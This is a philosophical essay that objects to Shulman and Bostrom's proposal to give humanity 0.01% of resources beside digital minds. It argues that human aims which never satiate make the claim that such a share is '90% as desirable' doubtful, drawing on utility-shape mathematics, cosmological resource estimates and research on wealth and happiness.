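# Human Aims That Never Run Out: An Objection to Giving Humanity a Small Share of Resources Beside Digital Minds

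## The claim that a small share is enough for humans

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests could matter morally for their own sake. It isn't clear whether any exist yet. If people build them in large numbers, humans and digital minds will have to share energy, land and eventually the matter of other stars, and philosophers have begun to ask how. One answer is to give digital minds nearly everything and humans a tiny fraction, on the grounds that the total will be large enough for that fraction to make humans very rich. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, gave a version in which humans get 0.01%. An obvious objection is that some human aims, such as settling ever more of space or having ever more descendants, can never be completed, so anyone who holds one would give up almost all they could have achieved by accepting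 so small a share.

### Why digital minds could have strong claims

Most people who work on the question think digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, counting as a digital mind any computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. (Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.)

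Shulman and Bostrom's argument concerns super-beneficiaries, beings far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being. Philosophers used to call such a being a "utility monster", after a 1974 thought experiment by Robert Nozick, but Shulman and Bostrom drop the term as pejorative. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some are mundane. A digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine, so a given income buys more life for it. Computer chips cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. More speculatively, designers might remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, make pleasures as intense as the worst pains, or give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy (their example is a preference that there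 be at least fourteen stars). Different theories of well-being make different items on the list relevant, which is why Shulman and Bostrom think the conclusion is fairly robust. For example, someone who doubts that machines can feel pleasure may still have to consider their preferences or achievements.

The list also includes the ease of copying software, which is an odd fit. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, points out that digital minds could outnumber humans without any one of them using resources more efficiently. That seems right, though numbers alone can still generate large claims, and in the early years they may be the main source of those claims. Median estimates in Caviola and Saad's survey had digital minds matching the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the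 first one. The same respondents gave a median estimate of only 7.5% for the share of the total that would come from minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity after ten years. This low figure doesn't contradict Shulman and Bostrom, because they are talking about mature technology.

Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life, and in a shortage this efficiency is a powerful reason to favour the digital minds. It can carry weight even for people who aren't utilitarians. Under a universal basic income, every person receives the same payment. If digital minds count as persons and multiply quickly, that payment falls below what a human body needs. If the state instead rations the money by how much good it does, it will pay for a year of life for a digital mind rather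 than a day for a human. A simple utilitarian would give the digital minds everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful.

### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

- (A) humans get 100%;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, they put (C) at about 99.99% as good as (B), because 99.99% of the resources, in the same hands, yield about 99.99% of the well-being. (A) could do terribly by the same standard. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) estimated in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the resources within humanity's reach could support roughly 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or around 10^58 digital minds. On those figures, a universe kept for biological humans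 would hold one life for every 10^23 digital minds it could have held.

The objection concerns Shulman and Bostrom's other estimate, that from "an ordinary human perspective" (C) may be 90% or more as desirable as (A). *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) repeats both figures almost unchanged, alongside some larger minimum shares for humanity. If both figures are right, people who don't know which moral theory is true, or which side would win a struggle, should gladly give up some chance of (A) and some chance of (B) for a better chance of (C). Shulman and Bostrom think describing such a future is the easy part, and worry more about how to stop one party from trampling the other later. The objection about human aims applies even if everyone honours the arrangement forever.

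The only reason they give for the 90% figure is the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would make possible, many orders of magnitude above current totals. *Questions about and Objections to* argues, fairly, that this is not enough. The 90% figure requires both that 0.01% would be a lot by present standards and that the other 99.99% would add little, and great wealth supports only the first. The missing step is presumably diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less than the one before.

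Bostrom and colleagues state that step outright in their own paper. They take it that most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing returns to wealth, and plausibly to power too: most people would prefer certain power over one life, their own, to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Each option gives one life on average, so somebody who valued power in strict proportion to the number of lives would be indifferent. That is a decent reason to think ordinary preferences bend. It concerns ten lives, though, and a preference that bends at ten lives needn't tell us much about somebody who wants ten galaxies for a cause. (Exactly how much bending would produce a figure of 90% is a piece of mathematics for the next section.)

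One of the works that Shulman and Bostrom cite for the wealth, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also fits awkwardly with the claim that a small share is enough. It argues that the accessible universe could sustain a very large population living happy lives, so each year of delay in settling it loses a great deal of good. By that reasoning, additional stars keep adding value. According to the Arb Research commentary, Bostrom also suggested there that future humans might find new ways to reach very high well-being that take a lot of resources, in which case even the self-interested benefit of more resources might not level off early. He said only that this may be so, and the 90% figure is also tentative, so the two works do not contradict each other outright.

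### How much 0.01% comes to

Reachable resources are the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to and use. Bostrom and colleagues put them at 10^18 to 10^20 stars, assuming no other civilization has got there first. For this estimate they cite *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far self-copying probes could travel before the expansion of space put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

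One ten-thousandth of that is 10^14 to 10^16 stars. The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10^11, so the human share would equal 400 to 40,000 Milky Ways. Divided among eight billion people, it would be 12,500 to 1.25 million stars each. If the whole could support 10^35 biological lives, the human share could support 10^31.

As an upper bound, Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain 10^21 to 10^23 stars. A 0.01% share would be 2 million galaxies. Spacecraft would not get as far. The volume they could reach is proportional to the cube of their top speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light Ord's total falls a thousandfold, to 10^18 to 10^20 stars.

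| Speed | Galaxies within reach | 0.01% of them | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 11,600 | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 76,200 | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 413,000 | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Light speed | about 20 billion | about 2 million | Ord |

(The two sets of numbers don't line up exactly. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, while Ord uses a later and higher estimate of how densely galaxies fill space.)

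These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. They also don't account for how much of the matter anyone could use, and Ord notes that dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98% of it. But even if usable resources were a million times scarcer than the low estimate, 0.01% of them would still amount to a hundred million stars.

### The basic income and epsilon-magnanimity

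Bostrom and colleagues give a more down-to-earth example of how wealth makes generosity easier. They imagine the world economy growing until 5% of it would pay every human $40,000 a year, with futuristic healthcare and entertainment on top. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the cash alone comes to about $300 trillion a year, so the economy would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on whether it is measured by purchasing power or at market exchange rates, and reaching it would take about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines have human-level intelligence in the form of emulated brains.

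Five per cent is 500 times 0.01%, so the economy would have to grow another 500-fold, or about nine more doublings, to pay the same income from a 0.01% share. At Hanson's slower pace, that means fifteen years of growth instead of six.

From cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues draw a principle they call *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. It holds that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They picture a planner who cares mostly about what people want to eat and only slightly about animals. While society is poor, the planner lets factory farms keep meat cheap. As society gets richer, the cost of helping the animals shrinks relative to everything else, until even very slight concern for them is enough to change the planner's decision. A planner with no concern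 for animals would have no reason to change it, however rich society became.

They apply this to what they call resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can fulfil. If such a value has a little support, and the only objection to fulfilling it is the resources it would use, then it should get the minute fraction it needs. Basic incomes qualify, and so might many community goods, ethical ideals and sentimental projects. Bostrom and colleagues argue that many people alive now would prefer such a future. They add that it hedges against moral error, since some of these values may turn out to be correct and honouring them takes very few resources. They also argue that anybody who wants to be charitable, or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has reason to favour it.

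The principle is persuasive for the values it covers. But it applies only to "satiable" values, and Bostrom and colleagues add in passing that the values they have in mind show diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets". They never claim that every human value is like this. The principle doesn't cover a person whose aim would absorb any number of galaxies, and the objection to policy (C) starts with that person.

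### What the share is a share of

"A fixed small share" can mean at least three different things, and early on they give very different results. Nobody is proposing, for example, that humanity live on 0.01% of the world economy as it was in 2017. That economy was about $81 trillion, so humanity would get $8.1 billion a year, or roughly one dollar per person.

Suppose everything humans own today is one unit, and the total grows to a million units. If humans hold 0.01% of the total, they have 100 units. If they instead keep what they already own and receive 0.01% of new wealth, they have just under 101, which is practically the same. But when the total has grown only to ten units, the first rule leaves them with a thousandth of what they own today, while the second leaves them slightly richer than they are now. The two rules give similar results once the total has grown far beyond ten thousand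 times its present size.

A fixed stock of resources, unlike a fixed fraction, does not grow with the total. If the agreement gives humans 100 units, they have 0.01% of a total of one million. When the total reaches a billion, a 0.01% share is 100,000 units, but the fixed stock is still 100. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a comfortable life, but someone who wants to keep building would eventually have to stop if they had only the fixed stock. With the fraction, they could continue at one ten-thousandth of the scale they might have had.

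From here on, a small share means a fraction of the growing total, after the total has become vast. Humans hold 0.01% of all resources, and their holdings grow with the total until they reach 0.01% of everything reachable. This is the most natural reading of Shulman and Bostrom's policies, which divide up all resources without specifying who owned what beforehand. The fraction stays the same however many humans there are, so if the population grows faster than the total, each person has less.

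### The objection in four premises

1. Some humans have aims that do not satiate: no limited amount of resources fulfils them completely or almost completely.
2. A small share leaves those aims mostly unfulfilled.
3. People would keep the aims after careful reflection, with full information and time to make their views consistent.
4. The frustration of those aims is a reason to give humans more than a small share.

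The following sections test these in turn, trying the first two on one kind of aim at a time.

The objection relies on the same arithmetic that makes (C) look so good on the total view. A linear aim is one whose fulfilment grows in proportion to resources. If humans would have devoted their resources to such an aim under either policy, (C) fulfils it only 0.01% as well as (A). For someone with that aim, the 90+% estimate is too high by a factor of about 9,000.

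But premise (2) doesn't follow from premise (1). An aim can keep benefiting from more resources forever and still be mostly achieved with very few, if the later gains are small enough. Also, premise (1) is about *some* humans, while Shulman and Bostrom write about an ordinary perspective. A few people who each want a galactic empire wouldn't refute an estimate about ordinary people, so it matters how common such aims are and how much weight people give them relative to their other concerns.

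Premise (3) rules out aims that depend on a mistake, or that would fade once someone understood what a galaxy's worth of the same thing would be like. Even people who accept the earlier premises can object to premise (4), the moral one, because any star that goes to an unlimited human aim comes out of the digital minds' share, and their uses for it may also be unlimited.

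## What makes an aim satiable or not

An aim that can never be completed can still be served well by policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources. For example, someone with a library of ten million books might prefer a hundred billion but consider the difference small.

Economists routinely assume that people always want something more, but their reasons for assuming it do little to support the objection. *Lecture 8*, a set of University of Wisconsin notes on consumer theory, gives two versions of the assumption. Preferences are *monotone* if more of every good makes a person strictly better off. They are *locally non-satiated* if, for any bundle of goods x and any distance ε above zero, the person strictly prefers some bundle x′ within ε of x. Local non-satiation is the weaker condition, since the better bundle nearby needn't be a bigger one. Economists like it mostly because it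 is the weakest assumption that guarantees people spend their whole budget. Without it, the theory of rational choice would rule nothing out, since any behaviour could come from someone who was indifferent among all the options and picked at random.

But this only concerns whether a person could be better off, not by how much. The utility functions in the notes only rank options. If a function u ranks a person's options correctly, so does any strictly increasing function of u, such as u + 5 or 30u. Imagine three people who value an amount R of resources at R, ln R and R/(R + 1) respectively, the last of which never exceeds 1. All three always prefer more to less, so an economist could not tell them apart by watching them choose between definite amounts. Yet under (C) the first person loses 99.99% of the value they could have had, while the third may lose almost nothing.

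### What "90% as desirable" means

Choices between gambles do distinguish these people. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to put numbers on whole futures. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has the value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. A future worth more than 0.9 counts as "near-best".

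The same method gives Shulman and Bostrom's estimate a definite meaning, which they do not supply themselves. (C) is 90% as desirable as (A), in which humans get everything, for a person who is indifferent between these two prospects:

- (C) for certain;
- a 90% chance of (A) and a 10% chance of some bad outcome that serves as the zero point.

If (C) is worth more than 90% to them, they turn down the gamble. Someone with only a linear aim would give up a guaranteed (C) for any chance of (A) better than one in ten thousand.

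The method only works for people whose preferences are complete (they can rank any two prospects) and consistent in a few technical ways. It also doesn't separate how much people want something from how they feel about risk. A person might long for the other galaxies and still refuse to gamble humanity's future on them. Forethought addresses part of this problem by distinguishing hope from choice. Someone can think a gamble has the better expected outcome, and hope for it, while thinking it would be wrong to impose it on everybody else.

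How desirable (C) is as a percentage of (A) depends on the zero point, which is the outcome of losing the gamble. Suppose a person rates extinction at −100, bare subsistence at 0, a comfortable modern life at 60, (C) at 80 and (A) at 100. If losing means subsistence, (C) is 80% as desirable as (A). If losing means extinction, (C) is 180 points above the zero point and (A) is 200 points above it, so the figure is 90%. If losing means a comfortable modern life, (C) is 20 points above it and (A) is 40, so the figure is 50%. The person's preferences and the 20-point gap between (A) and (C) are the same in all three cases, so a defender of (C) can get a higher percentage just by choosing a worse zero point.

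From here on, the zero point is bare subsistence for everyone alive. (For aims that could use galaxies, subsistence is so close to nothing that the difference doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

The percentage also compares (C) with the best option, though people can easily mistake it for a judgement about how good (C) is in itself. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes being "good enough" in the sense of exceeding some absolute threshold of goodness from being "good enough" in the sense of being reasonably close to the best outcome available. Thousands of stars per person would be good enough in the absolute sense by almost anybody's standards. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is comparative, and the two measures can differ greatly. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the Forethought essay, warns that a future could be wonderful compared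 with today's world and still fall radically short of what was possible.

### Six shapes

Let R be the resources that go to an aim and T the total resources within reach, so the small share is T/10,000. The fraction of an aim's full value that this share achieves depends on how value rises with R.

A bounded aim has a ceiling. A simple formula is R/(R + h), where h is the amount that gets halfway there. Light to read by works roughly like this, since the first lamp does most of the good and nobody would notice the hundredth. If h is a millionth of the total, the small share is a hundred times h and delivers 100/101 of the ceiling, or 99%. But if h is a hundredth of the total, the small share delivers only 1% of what the whole would. So a ceiling is no help to (C) unless people can get near it cheaply. (An argument about ethical views, which comes up later, has bounded views behaving like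 linear ones in a large enough universe.)

A logarithmic aim has no ceiling. Its value is ln(R/R0), where R0 is the resources needed for subsistence, so every doubling of resources adds the same amount. A worker with such an aim would value a raise from $20,000 to $40,000 as much as a later one from $40,000 to $80,000. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to how much a person already has. Adding up those values gives a logarithm.

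With a square-root aim, the value of resources R is √R, so it takes four times the resources to get twice the value. For example, someone who buys square plots of land to take long straight walks across them needs four times the area to double the length of the walk. With a linear aim, value is proportional to R. A soup kitchen that pays a fixed price per meal can feed twice as many people on twice the money.

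A finish-line aim is worth 0 until R reaches some goal G, and 1 from then on. The standard example is bus fare, since half the fare won't get you on the bus and double the fare is no better than the exact amount. Under (C), a human project that needs a hundredth of a galaxy would get all it needs, but one that needs 1% of all resources would achieve no value.

A share-based aim depends on R/T, or on how R compares with what others have. Control of a company takes more than half the voting shares, however large the company grows, so such an aim gains nothing from the astronomical wealth on which Shulman and Bostrom rely. But it matters a lot who the others are. A person who wants to be the richest human can succeed equally well under (A) and (C), since the comparison doesn't include digital minds.

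| Shape of the aim | Value of R | What a 0.01% share delivers, compared with having everything |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, halfway at a millionth of the total | R/(R + h), h = T/1,000,000 | 99% |
| Bounded, halfway at a hundredth of the total | R/(R + h), h = T/100 | 1% |
| Logarithmic, total 10^10 times subsistence | ln(R/R0) | 60% |
| Logarithmic, total 10^20 times subsistence | ln(R/R0) | 80% |
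| Logarithmic, total 10^40 times subsistence | ln(R/R0) | 90% |
| Square-root | √R | 1% |
| Linear | R | 0.01% |
| Finish-line | 0 below G, 1 from G upwards | 100% if G is at most T/10,000, otherwise 0% |
| Share-based, needing a majority of everything | 0 up to T/2, 1 above it | 0% |

### How much bending the 90% figure needs

The logarithmic rows come from one calculation. If the total is 10^k times subsistence, having everything is worth ln(10^k), or k × ln 10. The small share is 10^(k − 4) times subsistence, so it is worth (k − 4) × ln 10, which is 1 − 4/k of the value of having everything. This is because going from subsistence to owning everything takes k tenfold increases, and (C) leaves out the last four.

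We can roughly estimate k from Bostrom and colleagues' figure of 10^35 biological human lives for the resources within reach. Dividing it by eight billion people leaves about 10^25 lifetimes' worth of resources for each of them, so k is about 25 and (C) is 84%. Their figure for digitally implemented minds, 10^58, would put k at about 48 and (C) at 92%, but humans would presumably have to become digital to live on so few resources. The estimate isn't very sensitive to mistakes. If 10^35 is too low by a factor of ten, (C) rises from 84% to a little under 85%. Very long lives would make more difference. If people each wanted a billion ordinary lifetimes, they would need a billion times more resources for subsistence, and (C) would drop to about 75%.

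Logarithmic aims are therefore a clear case where the objection's premise (1) is true and premise (2) is hard to defend. At least for biological humans, with subsistence as the zero point, the small share delivers 84%, slightly less than Shulman and Bostrom's 90%, but their estimate is so tentative that 84% seems close enough.

Diminishing returns alone do not ensure that a small share of resources achieves most of an aim's value. With a square-root aim, each extra star is worth less than the one before, but (C) still loses 99% of the value. More generally, if value is R^a for some exponent a between 0 and 1, the small share delivers 10^(−4a) of the full value. That is 10% when a is 0.25 and about 40% when a is 0.1. Reaching 90% requires an a of about 0.011. At that exponent, value barely grows with resources, and doubling it takes roughly 10^26 times as much.

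Bostrom and colleagues say most people would prefer certain power over one life to a 10% chance of power over ten. If value is R^a, the certain option is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 10^a/10, which is less than 1 for every exponent below 1. Somebody with a square-root aim would therefore clearly prefer the certain option (1 against 0.32), yet they get only 1% from (C). To support the 90% figure, people would have to prefer certain power over one life to a 90% chance of power over ten thousand. Many people probably would, but mainly because losing would leave them with no say over their own lives, which is a dreadful outcome, so their choice wouldn't show that they see little value in the other 9,999.

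### Satiable principles

Political philosophers have their own notion of satiability, from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, quotes Raz's definition: a principle is satiable if "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met", after which nothing could satisfy it to a higher degree. Raz thought that a principle of making people happy is satiable and a principle of maximizing pleasure is not, and he complained that utilitarians interpret the first as if it were the second. He also claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable, but admitted that he could argue for this in the case of only one candidate.

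Raz held that fundamental moral principles are satiable, which would mean that none could demand ever more galaxies for anybody. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, argues that Raz's later work undermines this claim. Raz imagined a lifeguard who can save either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. He said that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save the three because that comes closer to doing everything that reason requires. Edward replies that anyone who allows such impossible demands must also be open to insatiable principles.

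That seems too quick. A demand to save five people has a definite end, which a lifeguard with a faster boat would reach. The demand is impossible because of the lifeguard's situation, whereas no better equipment would let anyone maximize pleasure once and for all. The same distinction shows why Raz's notion is inadequate here. A project that requires 1% of all resources is satiable in his sense, because some amount would complete it, yet it achieves nothing under (C), while a logarithmic aim is insatiable in his sense and does well. His definition depends only on whether a principle has an end, not on how far away the end is or how much good people do along the way.

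Huseby's own discussion gets closer to the idea of "almost completely". He discusses the political philosopher Liam Shields's principle that everyone should have sufficient autonomy. In one sense nobody is ever fully autonomous, because a person can always have more options and deliberate better. But Huseby accepts that past some point the extra options make no difference to how anyone lives, and that autonomy is then sated "for practical purposes". An aim like that counts as bounded for this argument, even if tiny improvements remain possible.

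Benefiting from more resources is also different from having a claim to them, since someone might gain from a second galaxy without being owed it. Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, treat the satiability of a good's value and the satiability of justice as separate possible grounds for holding that claims above a threshold fall outside justice. The shapes in the table concern only what a person gains by their own standards, while premise (4) of the objection concerns what anybody is owed.

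### One person with several aims

In Huseby's example, somebody is perfectly nourished, but more vitamin D would give them a nice tan. Nourishment is a satiable aim that has already been met, so the extra vitamin adds no nourishment and serves a different aim. Real people have many aims, and when resources stop mattering for health and comfort, they may start to matter for something else. Judging (C) from a person's point of view therefore means considering all their aims together.

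In the simplest model, a person puts a weight w on a linear aim and 1 − w on satiable ones, with each scaled so that 0 is the zero point and 1 is what the aim gets under (A). If the small share fully meets the satiable aims, then (C) is worth

w × 0.0001 + (1 − w) × 1,

which is very nearly 1 − w. A person with w = 0.05 rates (C) at 95%, and a person with w = 0.5 rates it at 50%. The 90% estimate holds only if w is at most about a tenth. It is a little stricter if the small share delivers 99% of the satiable aims, when w can be no more than 9%. If the person's other aims are logarithmic and get 84%, (C) falls short of 90% even with no linear aim at all.

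Suppose someone's satiable aims are all fully met and their linear aim gets nothing. Their weight w is the largest risk of falling to subsistence that they would accept for the chance to have the linear aim fully met as well. A tenth is a fairly high risk to take for distant galaxies, so many people's weights are plausibly lower, though one can imagine zealots who would accept far more.

Forethought does nearly the same calculation for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. It divides belief equally among two bounded theories and one linear theory, and considers a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people living on Earth or beyond it. This future is worth 0.8 of the best feasible one on the bounded theories and 0.0001 on the linear theory. Giving the linear theory a third of the weight therefore lowers the average to about 0.53, which makes a very good future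 mediocre.

The essay then raises a difficulty that also applies to w. Scaling every theory from 0 to 1 assumes that they all have the same amount at stake, and nothing requires scaling them that way. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who always scaled a linear theory by its best possible outcome would have had to cut the value it assigned to any project to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Forethought finds absurd.

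A person with a truly linear aim values each galaxy at a fixed amount, so their w goes up as the reachable universe gets bigger. Suppose they value a million settled galaxies as much as everything else they want put together. Settling all four billion galaxies in reach is then worth 4,000 times the rest of their aims. Their w is above 0.999, and (C), which gives them 400,000 galaxies and everything else they want, is worth about 0.035% of (A). To keep w down to a tenth, they would have to value their other aims at nine times all four billion galaxies. If w instead stays at a tenth whatever astronomers discover, each galaxy is worth less merely because there are more of them elsewhere. The person then cares about the fraction they hold, which makes the aim share-based.

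So it is harder than it sounds to give a linear aim a weight of a tenth. If the aim is really linear and matters noticeably at the scale of one planet or one galaxy, it outweighs everything else at the scale of billions of planets or galaxies. Most people who feel some pull towards expansion without being ruled by it are probably better described as having an aim whose value grows more slowly beyond some scale, and for them the question is what that scale is.

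Adding up weighted aims also assumes that success with one makes up for failure with another. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors, so that one bad failure ruins the whole. Its example scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. A missionary who thinks that comfort is pointless while the mission fails has preferences of this kind. If aims are multiplied, with w as the exponent on the linear aim and the satiable aims fully met, (C) is worth 0.0001^w. At w = 0.1 that is 40%, compared with 90% when aims are added, and w would have to be about 0.011 for (C) to reach 90%.

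### Averages over people

The average rating across a population can be high even if some people lose almost all of what they could have had. Suppose 95% of humans have only satiable aims and rate (C) at 99%, while the other 5% have only a linear aim and rate it at 0.01%. The average is 94%, comfortably above Shulman and Bostrom's figure, but in a population of eight billion, 400 million people bear that loss.

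The average also depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. *Lecture 8* gives the extreme case, in which one person's utilities cover a very wide range and everybody else's lie between 0 and 0.001. Maximizing the total would then mean making that one person as happy as possible, even though other numbers would fit the same preferences equally well. Giving each person a scale from 0 to 1 seems fairer, but it assumes that a man who wants a quiet retirement and a woman who wants to fill a thousand galaxies with cathedrals have the same amount to lose.

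Shulman and Bostrom's "ordinary human perspective" may mean a typical person's perspective rather than an average. If so, it hides even more of the differences between people. If the typical person is the median one, nearly half of humanity could care only about a linear aim, and the estimate of 90% or more would still be correct.

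## Evidence on whether human wants run out

Policy (C) gives humans 0.01% of resources. Whether many people would lose badly under it depends on what they want. Psychologists and economists have collected a fair amount of evidence on this, but all of it comes from people who have never had access to more than one planet's resources.

### An imaginary lottery in 33 countries

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked the question most directly. They surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples on six continents, and told them to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", however unrealistic. Participants then chose how much money they wanted in that life from the prizes in a hypothetical lottery, all of which had the same odds. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, which at the time would have made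 the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that he used a lottery so that the thought of long hours, risky investments or crime wouldn't put anybody off a large sum.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the median person wanted at most $1 million. But most Americans, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*, said they would need at least 95 million euros. Fewer than a quarter of all participants took the $100 billion. The proportion ranged from 8% to 39% by country, with Indonesia near the top and the UK below 20%.

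By coincidence, $10 million is 0.01% of $100 billion, the same fraction as in (C). Most people who were offered the full $100 billion for free chose $10 million or less, which seems to support Shulman and Bostrom.

But this answer is odd, because someone who needs only $10 million for themselves and also cares a little about malaria or the local cathedral would do better to take the $100 billion and give most of it away. Perhaps these people have no aims that more money would serve, or perhaps they thought great wealth would ruin their lives. It seems most likely that they took a question about their ideal life to be about their own comfort, in which case their answers are little evidence of what they want for the world.

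People who chose the top prize tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. Gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference. The top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and emphasize group life more, but China has both traits and few people there had unlimited wants, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*

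When Bain and Bongiorno asked what people would do with the money, the top-prize group were more likely to mention helping others, yet they ranked helping others no higher among their values than everyone else did. Bain calls this an inconsistency. The answers may be consistent, since a person with $100 billion soon runs out of things to buy for themselves and, even with only ordinary concern for others, has a lot left to spend on helping them.

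Choosing the top prize doesn't prove that a person's wants are unlimited either. Some people who chose it might have stopped at a trillion dollars if the list had gone that far. So 8–39% is probably too high an estimate of the share of people with unlimited wants for their own lives.

Economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked existing evidence. Richard Easterlin had used a large US study, run from 1975 to 1991, in which people said which of ten goods they had and which they wanted, such as a vacation home, a second car or nice clothes. He concluded that people want about two more goods than they have, however rich they get. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants and a substantial proportion had none. Only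 about half wanted "a lot of money" or a job that paid much more than average.

This is a good rebuttal of Easterlin, but it is weaker as evidence that wants run out because, as the paper's reviewers objected, a person who owns all ten goods may want an eleventh. Bain also quotes a journal editor, an economics professor, who rejected the paper partly on the grounds that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation.

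### Does happiness level off?

Other researchers have looked for an income at which money stops making people happier. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rises with income and then flattens somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported no flattening. He had used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income.

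The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and found both patterns in Killingsworth's data (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). Among the least happy 15–20% of people, happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $100,000, perhaps because money doesn't cure the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement and depression. Among people of middling happiness, it kept rising with log income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

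These effects are small. The median person at $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's older data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third as much effect as a headache.

The evidence for the $100,000 threshold is also weaker than it looks. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the threshold from the 2010 study rather than estimating it from the new data. They fitted separate lines above and below it, which allowed happiness among the unhappiest people to jump at $100,000. *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) objects that comparing rich people with poor people doesn't show how a raise would affect anyone's happiness.

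Lotteries help show whether money causes satisfaction, since luck decides who wins. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) compared Swedes who had won large prizes with matched players who hadn't. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the gain showed no sign of fading, though the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So money does seem to increase life satisfaction for a long time, at least for sums the size of these prizes.

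Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* reports that Killingsworth has since compared his American sample with a group of millionaires from around the world and another from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. Data on the very rich are scarce, though, and Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues could find only one earlier sample of millionaires, which had 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list.

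Researchers disagree about whether happiness keeps rising with income. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that psychologists at Purdue and the University of Virginia found that in every region of the world, happiness stopped increasing above a certain income, and in some places life satisfaction then fell. Killingsworth himself told CBS News that it's "hard to say" whether happiness eventually levels off.

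### Why the curve can't be extended to galaxies

Even if Killingsworth is right about today's incomes, his results are not enough to support (C). They may seem to support it because a logarithmic aim does fairly well under (C), getting 84% of its full value on the estimate given earlier.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness* reports that incomes in his data range from $10,000 to just over $500,000 a year. That is a factor of fifty, or 1.7 tenfold increases, whereas getting from bare subsistence to an equal share of everything within reach takes about 25. Very different curves look alike over so short a range. Suppose happiness grows as R^0.1, where R is resources. A logarithm that matches this curve at $10,000 and $500,000 differs from it in between by at most a third of a point on the 100-point scale, which would be hard to detect. Yet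 if happiness grows as R^0.1, (C) delivers only 40% of the full value. A curve that slowly approaches a ceiling could fit the same data, and (C) would then deliver more than 99%.

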